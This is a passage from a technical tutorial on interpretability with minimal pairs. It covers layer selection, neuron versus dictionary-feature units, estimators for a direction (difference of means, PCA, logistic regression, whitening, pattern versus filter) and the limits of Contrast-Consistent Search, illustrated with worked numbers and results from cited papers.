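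A mismatch at the first token can distort the activation difference recorded at the last token. Tuomi changed "The" to "the" at the start of one member of the hot-dog pair, and the cosine similarity between the difference and a clean reference fell from 0.85 to 0.64 at layer 20. Starting both members of a pair with the same few words keeps the change away from the first token.

### Layer

Researchers usually fit a direction at every layer, score each one and look for the layer with the highest score. They test every layer because no theory predicts where a given property will be clearest, and because one run of the model produces the activations at all of them.

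Reporting that peak as the result is a mistake. If a model encodes nothing about the property and someone tests a probe on 100 inputs at each of 32 layers, each accuracy will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 32 scores would average about 60% if they were independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so the real bias from picking the highest score is smaller, but it is always upward.

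The remedy is to split the pairs into three parts: one to fit a direction at each layer, a second to choose the layer, and a third, used only once, for the final score. Shu's division of names into training, development and test groups would work. Anyone who tries several positions or units has to choose those on the second part too.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall the 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported places in the fish's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. They point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the whole procedure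 on such a network, including layer selection, is an easy way to see how much of a score comes from searching.

The layer with the best score also need not be the one where the model "stores" the property. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) found that the direction changes with depth for 17 concepts, including plurality, negation, sentiment and deception. The study covers 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and uses about 250 pairs per concept. At every layer, Henry took the difference of means at the last token and computed a separation score, which is the distance between the two class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. Henry then divided the layers into zones where this score dips, averaging 2.2 zones per concept, and compared the directions at the start and end of each zone.

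Their mean cosine similarity was 0.285. To measure how much of the change was noise, Henry split the pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models the two estimates had a mean similarity of 0.970, so sampling error explains very little of the change. Henry notes that the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the 0.970 comes from the layers with the best separation, and directions at the start of a zone are noisier. The 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end, since longer zones allow more change. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the difference between the two figures.

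The early direction may survive the change that Henry calls rotation. Layers add to the residual stream, so the difference at the end of a zone is the difference at the start plus whatever the layers in between contributed. If that contribution is perpendicular to the starting difference, a cosine of 0.285 means that the final difference is about 3.5 times as long as the first (1/0.285). The early direction could still be there in full, alongside a larger contribution from later layers. Whether or not it survives, a direction from layer 10 may be a poor probe at layer 25.

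Based on the rotation, Henry proposed probing at the "handoff layer", the first layer after the zone, where the direction should have settled. He tested this by removing the concept's direction at the chosen layers and measuring how much separation remained at the final layer. Handoff layers did better than the separation peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But handoff layers are also deeper, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild what was removed.

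The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that handoff layers kept a large advantage over other layers at matched depth. That comparison was faulty because the control removed the direction at a single layer, while the handoff condition removed it at two or three on average, some of them much deeper. Version 2, from August, matches both the number of layers and their depth. The handoff layers then do better in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance, and Henry withdraws the claim. Version 2 also retracts claims that the advantage depended on model size and attention design. Removing the direction after the zone works better than removing it at the peak, apparently because it is later.

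Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions, so the separation depends on that direction. Henry designed a behavioural test but did not run it, so it is unknown whether the removal also changed the models' behaviour.

If the goal is only to read a property, the exact layer may not matter enough to justify much effort in choosing it. In six of the models, Henry compared directions from the peak layer and the handoff layer on held-out pairs. Their AUROCs differed by 0.0055, with a confidence interval that includes zero. However, the pairs were easy to separate, which left little room for a difference.

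A claim such as "the model represents deception at layer 18" needs more support than a peak in a layer-by-layer curve. Henry checked whether two halves of the data gave the same handoff layer. In seven models, they agreed for between 6 and 14 of the 17 concepts. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, they agreed for only 3 of 16, and the direction reproduced with a similarity of only 0.760, even though a probe could still classify held-out pairs almost perfectly. This model spreads each contrast over more dimensions, so the difference of means needs perhaps 15 times as many pairs to stabilize. Splitting the pairs in half takes minutes and would reveal the instability before anyone drew conclusions about a layer.

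### Whole vectors and smaller units

The residual-stream vector is the natural unit for asking whether a property is present at some position, because later layers can only work with what is in the stream. It does not show which part of the network put the property there. For that, researchers turn to smaller units:

- A neuron is one hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron. Its activation is a single number, and it adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream.
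- An attention head is one of several parallel parts of a layer's attention, each with its own pattern of reading from earlier tokens.
- A dictionary feature comes from a sparse autoencoder that someone trained afterwards, so it brings in that second network's errors along with the model's own structure.

In the hot-dog example, the perceptron's contribution to the difference at "dog" in layer 4 was about five times as long as attention's. The ten neurons that pushed hardest towards food supplied only about a tenth of the push, and hundreds of others supplied the rest. For the transfer to "was", Tuomi identified a single head in layer 5. At "was", this head gave "dog" 91% of its attention in the hot-dog sentence and 74% in the cold-dog sentence. A search through neurons alone would have found many small contributors and missed the transfer.

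### Ranking units by paired difference

With thousands of units to choose from, researchers rank them by how strongly they separate the two sides. A common measure is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the average activations by the typical spread:

d = (m₊ − m₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are a unit's average activations on the two sides, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used this measure to find dictionary features for topic, sentiment and style in diffusion language models, which write by gradually restoring corrupted text. They used contrast sets, such as sports news against business news, and kept at most 50 features per layer for each side.

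This formula ignores the matching when examples come in pairs. Suppose a feature's activations are 2, 6 and 10 on the positive members of three pairs and 1, 5 and 8 on the negative ones. The formula gives 0.35 because the feature varies so much from sentence to sentence. The differences within pairs are 1, 1 and 2, and dividing their mean by their standard deviation gives 2.3.

Sign consistency, a cruder measure, is the share of pairs in which the unit's difference has the same sign. A single outlier pair barely changes it. However, both measures ignore the size of the effect, so a neuron that shifts only slightly in every pair ranks highest. Multiplying the average difference by the length of the vector that the unit adds to the residual stream gives the size of its contribution.

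How many pairs does this take? Consider a dictionary of 16,384 features, none of which has anything to do with the property, so that each difference is positive or negative at random. The chance that one feature has the same sign in all n pairs is 2 × (½)ⁿ, because the signs could be all positive or all negative. The expected number of such features is therefore

16,384 × 2 × (½)ⁿ

With 10 pairs, the expected number of features that are perfectly consistent by chance is 16,384/512 = 32, and some of them would surely look meaningful. With 20 pairs, it is about 0.03. Each extra pair halves the number, so doubling the candidates requires one more pair to keep it the same. Searching 32 layers with a dictionary of this size at each means 524,288 candidates, so 25 pairs are needed to keep the number at about 0.03. If the researcher also accepts features that break the pattern in one of the 20 pairs,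 the expected number for a single layer rises from 0.03 to about 0.66.

Real dictionaries should produce fewer chance matches than this suggests, since most features are inactive on both members of a pair and their difference has no sign. But real pairs often overlap, which makes chance matches more likely. If ten of the twenty pairs are light rewordings of the other ten, the full set provides little more evidence than ten pairs would.

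A formal significance test serves the same purpose. Zhou and co-workers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. At an error rate of 1% and 16,384 features, each feature needs a p-value of about 0.0000006 or less, which a sign test can reach only with at least 22 pairs. These checks don't protect against an accidental difference that every pair shares, such as the final "s" of regular plurals.

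### The dispute over neurons

Ranking units is of little use if nobody can tell what the top ones do. Dictionary features became popular because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the three reasons researchers turned away from neurons: a neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

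In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October, gives a preliminary estimate for the open model Qwen3-32B. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks that many seemingly unrelated responses grow out of one another, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He also says that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one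 thing.

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small perceptrons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as the earlier JSON detector example showed, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

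Shone and Dunlap came to a similar view by looking at what neurons write into the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate it does not include the name. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

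Critics have mostly questioned how well these results generalize. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire also left one always-active part of its model out of its count, and including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but says nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.

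The two sides are partly measuring different things, because a model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons on each word even if every neuron had a clear function. inneratom-ai did not test the 90% figure, so the evidence for the claim about single neurons is Goodfire's own preliminary audits and the narrower result from Shone and Dunlap.

Neurons have a clear advantage for work with minimal pairs because they are already part of the model, so there is no second network to train or to introduce errors. The drawback is that there are so many of them. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, so with 20 pairs, two or three neurons would be expected to change with the same sign in every pair by chance. Neurons also don't seem to be the best detectors when labels are available, as they are with pairs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap,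 2026), neurons chosen without labels detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. It seems reasonable to measure a property with a direction in the whole activation vector and to look at the top neurons for clues about what that direction contains.

### Putting a contrast into words

A direction is a list of numbers, and the person who built the pairs supplies the label, such as "plural" or "evaluation". Several tools can describe a direction independently of that label. The oldest, the logit lens, compares an activation from the middle of the network with the stored vectors that the model uses for its final prediction, and lists the words that score highest. For a single input, these are mostly filler words. In the middle layers of Phi-2, both hot-dog sentences give words such as "not" and "more".

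In September 2026 Tuomi applied the lens to differences. If uₜ is the stored vector for word t, its score is

uₜ · (h₊ − h₋)

and whatever the two inputs share cancels. At layer 20, "hot dog" minus "cold dog" gives "delicious" and "flavor", while the reverse subtraction gives "grooming" and "Paw". Averaging several differences, such as "hot dog" minus "angry dog" and "hot dog" minus "pet dog", suppresses what belongs to one comparison only.

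The top words are only a rough guide to what the difference represents. Tuomi tested four contrasts on five copies of a Pythia model that differed only in their random starting weights. In all twenty cases the difference favoured words for the intended concept over words for its opposite, but the ten top words overlapped by only 8% on average between copies.

Silence means even less. A word stands out from chance only if its vector accounts for more than a certain share of the difference's squared length, approximately

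2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary and d here is the number of entries in the vector. For Phi-2 this is 0.89%. In a small Qwen model, the best food word at "dog" ranked only 60th, although a probe trained on ordinary food and animal nouns labelled that same "dog" correctly in both sentences with near certainty. A difference can also produce readable words that have no bearing on what the model does next. The hot-dog difference contains a temperature component, but moving the cold-dog activation along that component alone did nothing to turn the continuation towards food.

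Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in May 2026, produce sentences instead of word lists. One language model describes an activation in text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original gives a check that the logit lens lacks. With pairs, one can compare the descriptions of the two members. But the members of a good pair are nearly alike, and the tested difference might make up 2% of an activation's squared length. A description that preserves 95% of the activation could omit that difference, so the check should be whether the two rebuilt activations still differ as the originals do.

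Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing models fully into components and towards safety work that should produce results sooner. The company now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

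The third approach tests a description by having a model write texts based on it. In their November paper, Tigges and colleagues gave a model the description of a neuron and asked it to write texts that would activate that neuron. Some activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The same test works for a direction, with the dot product as the score. If the highest-scoring texts for a supposed plural direction are all about crowds of people, "plural" is the wrong label. It helps to include texts with ordinary scores too, because a text that scores higher than 10 billion tokens of real writing may put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

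## Turning paired differences into a direction

Recording both members of n pairs at one layer and position gives n positive and n negative activations. The usual methods for reducing these to a single direction can return quite different vectors from the same pairs, because some estimate how the activation moves when the property changes, while others look for the direction that best separates the two sides.

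### The difference of means

The simplest method averages each side and subtracts:

d = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁻

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations of the positive and negative members of pair i. The result estimates the average shift in activation when the property changes.

With matched pairs it seems natural to subtract within each pair first and average afterwards. That gives the same vector:

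(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁻

If the researcher shuffles the negatives, subtracting "The man in the park" from "The tables in the hall", the direction stays exactly the same. The benefit of pairing therefore comes from having the same content on both sides, which the researcher achieves or fails to achieve when writing the texts.

Matching pairs on topic can make the average difference much more precise. Suppose topic moves activations along some direction with a standard deviation of 3, while the differences within matched pairs vary along it with a standard deviation of only 0.5. With 100 matched pairs, the typical error in the average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. With 100 positives and 100 negatives on unrelated topics, it is about 3 × √(2/100) = 0.42. Keeping track of the pairs still helps afterwards, because the spread of their differences shows how precise the average is.

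### Principal components of the differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the most variable direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Standard PCA subtracts the mean first, so applying it to the paired differences removes their average, which is much of what they have in common, and finds how they vary around it.

Standard principal component analysis begins by centring the differences, which means subtracting their average from each one. If the differences are dᵢ = v + eᵢ, where v is the shift that all pairs share, their average is close to v, so centring removes v and leaves only the pair-specific parts. For example, the four differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1) all include a shift of 2 along the first axis. After centring they are (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the top component is the second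 axis, where the pairs differ.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describe a version that first multiplies each difference by a random sign:

bᵢ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), where bᵢ is +1 or −1

They don't explain the step, but its effect is easy to see. Flipping the last two differences in the example gives (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). The average is now zero, so centring removes nothing, and the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. In general, the variance of the flipped differences along a unit vector w is about

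(w · v)² + variance of (w · eᵢ)

whereas without the flips only the second term survives. Leaving out the centring has the same effect as the flips and involves no randomness.

Even with the flips, PCA can miss the shared shift. If v has length 1 and some pair-specific effect varies along a perpendicular direction with a standard deviation of 1.5, that effect has a variance of 2.25, while v contributes only 1. The top component then follows the pair-specific effect instead of v, and collecting more pairs doesn't help. In the difference of means, averaging over 100 pairs reduces the effect's standard deviation to about 0.15. When the positive member of each pair is known, there is little reason to prefer the top component. PCA is useful when the signs are unknown or when the property may need several directions. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so identifying which end means "plural"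 requires a few labelled examples.

### Logistic regression and the whitened difference

Logistic regression fits a probe that turns an activation into a probability:

P(positive | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Fitting adjusts w and b to make the true labels as probable as possible, and w serves as the direction. Its entries weight the activation's entries in the sum that best predicts the property in the training data.

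Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression can make use of the pairing. Fitted to the differences without b, it minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−w · dᵢ))

which only requires each positive member to score higher than its own partner. A pair about parks and a pair about tables can then sit in quite different parts of the activation space without disturbing the fit.

With 100 pairs and 4,096 entries per activation, many vectors separate the training pairs perfectly, so a perfect training score is uninformative. Regularisation, usually a penalty on the length of w, largely determines which of these vectors the procedure returns.

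The whitened difference corrects the difference of means for the way activations vary:

w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that are noisy for other reasons. The difficulty is estimating C, which for 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With fewer inputs than entries it has no inverse at all. Researchers commonly add a constant to its diagonal, and as that constant grows, the result turns back into the plain difference of means.

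### Pattern and filter

In brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguished the way a signal shows up in the measurements, its pattern, from the best weighting for recovering the signal from the measurements, its filter. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper, apply the distinction to network activations. If the activation moves along v when the property changes, and the property varies independently of everything else in the data, then

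pattern = v

filter ∝ C⁻¹v

On a balanced set, the difference of means estimates the pattern. Whitening that difference gives the filter, which points in the same direction as a least-squares probe. Logistic regression also estimates a filter, but with a different loss.

The filter and the pattern can point in different directions. Suppose an activation has two entries, plural shifts it by (1, 0), and the noise in each entry has variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. Then the noise covariance C has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and the filter is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the pattern.

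Scored along the pattern, singular and plural lie 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1. Scored along (1, −0.8), they are still 1 apart, but the variance of the noise is now

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

so its standard deviation is 0.6 and the separation rises from 1.0 to 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, the AUROC goes from 0.76 to 0.88. The second entry contains no information about number whatever. It helps because it shares most of the first entry's noise, and subtracting 0.8 of it cancels that noise.

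Interpreting the filter as the way the network marks plural would lead to the false conclusion that plural lowers the second entry. Adding the filter to an activation would also lower that entry, which is one reason why reading a property and steering with it may need different directions. Multiplying a filter by C corrects the mistake by recovering the pattern. Here C(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along (1, 0).

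If the noise comes from content that both members of a matched pair share, it cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. Every difference is then exactly (1, 0), so the differences don't show the correlation. Their covariance is the right one for deciding which member of a pair is plural. But for a probe that classifies single inputs, the researcher needs the covariance of the activations themselves, preferably from the kind of text on which the probe will run.

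Sparse autoencoders contain both filters and patterns. Fel and colleagues point out that the encoder works as a filter, because it reads how active a dictionary feature is, and the decoder works as a pattern, because it writes the feature back into the activation. When minimal pairs are used to find a direction, a difference of means should therefore be compared with a decoder vector, and a probe with an encoder vector.

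Fel and colleagues also place the methods on a single scale. For a unit direction w, let R² be the squared correlation between the score and the property, and V the variance of the activations along w. One can then look for the direction that maximises

R² × Vᵞ

At γ = 0 only prediction counts, and the result is the filter. At γ = 1 it is the difference of means. As γ grows further, variance counts for more and the result approaches the first principal component of the activations. A range of values was tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can give away the type of bird. Classifiers were trained under a penalty for depending on a "background" direction. At the filter end of the range, accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy was only 61% to 63%. It rose quickly with γ and levelled off between 1 and 2. These results come from one image dataset,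 and the task was to stop a classifier from using a property, which favours the pattern, whereas detecting a property would favour the filter end.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

All of these methods except PCA require a label for which side of a pair has the property. When the property is truth, that label may be what the researcher wants to find out. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) for this case in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out, without relying on human answers, what a model internally represents as true even when its output is false.

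CCS starts from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". One completion is true, but nobody tells the method which. The two activations differ because of the final word and because of their truth:

dᵢ = u + sᵢt + eᵢ

where u is the effect of "Yes" as against "No", t the effect of true as against false, and sᵢ is +1 when "Yes" is the right answer and −1 when "No" is. Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" side and the average "No" activation from the "No" side. That removes u, while t survives if right answers are evenly split, because its sign changes from pair to pair. The centring that ruins PCA for grammatical number is exactly what CCS needs.

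A linear probe then turns the two centred activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. To answer the question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the average exceeds 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction is "true", and Burns and colleagues scored whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

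CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This would fit with the probe having found knowledge separate from the model's output. However, the prompt didn't mislead most of the models tested, so this evidence comes from only one model.

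### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy CCS's consistency condition. The argument for CCS had been that few features besides truth would. For example, suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to compute this feature. But then what the method finds depends on which features are easy to read from the activations, not on the logic of negation.

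They tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The pairs were about whether a review was positive or negative. Each prompt ended with an irrelevant word, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many CCS probes, differing only in their random starting values, instead sorted the pairs by the inserted word with 100% accuracy. PCA on the centred differences also found this word.

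Both members of a pair contain the same inserted word, so the word's own effect cancels in the subtraction. A linear method can separate banana pairs from shed pairs only if the activations also contain an interaction between the word and the answer. Neither matching the members of a pair nor centring the two sides over the whole dataset removes such interactions.

In a second experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion, attributed to someone called Alice, on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, so a model might well predict that the text would continue with her view. For FLAN-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt made Alice more insistent. The experiments show that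 a low loss is no evidence that CCS has found truth, though they don't show that CCS always fails.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that after centring removes the most salient difference, between the "Yes" and "No" wordings, the next most salient one may not reflect knowledge. It proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which can remove a distracting feature if the clusters correspond to that feature.

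### What the CCS loss does

Later work explains why CCS behaves this way. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with each half of the loss alone, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b and 30 random starts per dataset. Their average accuracies on the five datasets where CCS works well, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
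|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term, which was the idea behind the method, adds little. The confidence term is supposed only to rule out answering 0.5 to everything, but when Schouten and Bloem ruled that answer out in other ways, accuracy did not recover. The confidence term also pulls the probe towards directions with high variance, because probabilities near 0 or 1 require large scores. Probes trained on that term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS picks up whatever is most prominent.

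Schouten and Bloem argue that the two members' scores should be opposite relative to how much the activations vary along the direction. One of their versions comes down to finding the unit vector w that makes

(1/n) Σ (w · hᵢ⁺)(w · hᵢ⁻)

as negative as possible, with each side centred. The product is negative when the two members fall on opposite sides of zero, and it is large only if both are far from it. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on a random start. Where CCS was reliable the solution matched its accuracy, and where CCS varied from run to run the solution fell between its worst and best runs.

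PCA on the differences did noticeably worse in some cases. For the statements about cities, with activations recorded at the final full stop, the first component separated true from false with 51% accuracy and the second with 97%, because the differences varied more along another direction than along the truth direction.

The eigenvalues also help to check whether the pairs isolate one property. If they do, one eigenvalue should stand out. Two stood out for COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects on which CCS averaged 59% accuracy. The first one's direction tracked whether the proposed event was pleasant or unpleasant, a nuisance variable that the dataset's designers had not balanced within pairs. A researcher who kept only this direction would have mistaken sentiment for truth. The second one's direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best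 of the 30 CCS runs.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested how CCS responds to rewording and negation. They paired harmful claims about social groups with safe ones, followed each with "Yes" and "No", and ran 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. One of their measures, the contradiction index, multiplies the probe's probabilities for agreeing with both claims and for rejecting both, and adds the two products:

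p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

In the larger models, this index differed by only 0.073 between a set built strictly by negation and a mixed set that included freely worded opposites. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.322. The word "not" appeared in about half of the statements on each side, so its presence alone could not have predicted the labels.

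The control shows that the probe's scores depend on negation as well as on sentence shape. It doesn't show that the direction is a belief about harm, because if a probe responds to meaning at all, its scores should change when the meaning disappears. The analysis kept only layers that separated the two kinds of statement with at least 62.5% accuracy. In the larger models, 28% of layers reached 75% accuracy, but in the smaller ones only 1.6% did.

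### How the estimators compare

The methods have no single ranking, because the comparisons between them measure different things. For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues trained several probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise made-up answers in the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark. On held-out examples from that part, logistic regression from the best layer reached 92.8%, and an earlier method based on PCA reached 77.3%. When they applied the same directions to HaluEval's general user queries, the PCA method did better, with 80.1% against 71.0% for logistic regression.

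A filter fits the noise in its training data, so some loss of accuracy on new data is expected. A badly placed cut-off between the classes could also account for part of the drop. The examples were not minimal pairs either. The PCA method needs equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so when a dataset had unequal numbers, the researchers repeated examples to balance them.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared methods that return a subspace, meaning all combinations of a few directions. They measured how well a new probe can read the concept from the subspace (retention) and from what remains after the subspace is removed (leakage). They also measured how little information the subspace contains about a second concept (purity) and how much removing the subspace damages that concept (interference).

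Two of the five methods are multi-class versions of logistic regression and the whitened difference. A third takes the principal components of the class averages, and a fourth uses the covariance between activations and labels. The fifth, LEACE, measures the concept with a filter and subtracts the corresponding amount along the pattern. In HuBERT, a speech model, the first two methods had the best retention, almost perfect for speech sounds, but also very high leakage. LEACE did best overall. The third and fourth methods leaked about as little as LEACE but often had worse retention and purity.

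This is close to what the algebra of patterns and filters predicts. Removing a filter direction disables one probe, but the property still shifts the activation along the pattern, so another probe can detect it. Removing the pattern instead prevents any linear probe from detecting the property, at least in the data used for the estimate. LEACE guarantees zero leakage on the data it was fitted to, but it still leaked substantially on new data.

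In BERT, an older Google language model, Naowarat and colleagues found that logistic regression and LEACE gave distinct subspaces for gender, and that gender could be read from either one as accurately as from the full activation. High accuracy does not make a direction unique, so a claim that "the" gender direction is perpendicular to some other direction may hold for one estimator and fail for another. Computing both a difference of means and a regularised probe from the same pairs, and reporting the angle between them, takes almost no extra work.

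### When one direction is too few

Some properties have more than two values, even though the two members of a minimal pair suggest a single direction. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods for finding representations of six such properties: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They drew points from each representation, moved a model's activations towards those points, and had another model judge the resulting text for the concept's presence and variety, fluency, and instruction-following. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

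On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, a single difference of means scored 1.04. Five methods that use a subspace centred on the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59, too close together to rank. One of the five takes the difference of means between every pair of classes, such as mammals and reptiles, and combines these differences into a subspace. Much of the advantage came from the centre, since random points scattered around it scored 1.39 without any estimated directions, although random points did much worse in the other three models. In the larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method.

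This test put the single direction at a disadvantage, because Appapogu and colleagues replaced part of each activation with the sampled point, which for a single direction lies on a line through zero. Steering normally adds the direction to an intact activation. They had tried that too, but the model kept naming the same few animals. The result is good evidence that "animal" is more than one direction, but it has little bearing on two-valued properties such as singular and plural.

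Two-valued properties can also need several directions when they combine. Schouten and Bloem took statements that place a city in the right or the wrong country, and varied whether each statement affirmed or denied it. A statement is true if it affirms the right country or denies the wrong one. If a is +1 for affirmation and −1 for denial, and b is +1 for the right country and −1 for the wrong one, then truth is the product ab, the same kind of interaction that Shu measured for the colours of two people. They found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7b, one each for truth, whether the country was right, and whether the statement was an affirmation or a denial. The pairs have to include denials, because if every statement is affirmative, truth and the right country coincide and no estimator can separate them.

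One can check for further directions by running PCA, without centring, on half of the paired differences and seeing whether more than one component stands out and reappears in the other half. Distributed alignment search instead finds a subspace from the effects of swapping activations. Adding directions can also bring in information about other features. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 voices, and it worked poorly on new speakers. Using 1,172 voices with the same number of dimensions helped only a little. Enlarging the subspace from 40 dimensions to as many as 700 steadily improved how well it captured the new speakers, but it also came to contain more and more information about which speech sounds they were making. The number of dimensions therefore has to be chosen on held-out pairs, along with the layer and the position.

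## Testing the direction against chance, surface text and new wordings

If a direction gives the positive member the higher score in 95% of held-out pairs, the activations may encode the property, but there are other explanations. The two sides may differ in vocabulary, the researcher may have tried 32 layers and kept the best, or the texts may differ so much that almost any direction separates them. Each check below rules out one of these explanations, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work.

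### Text alone

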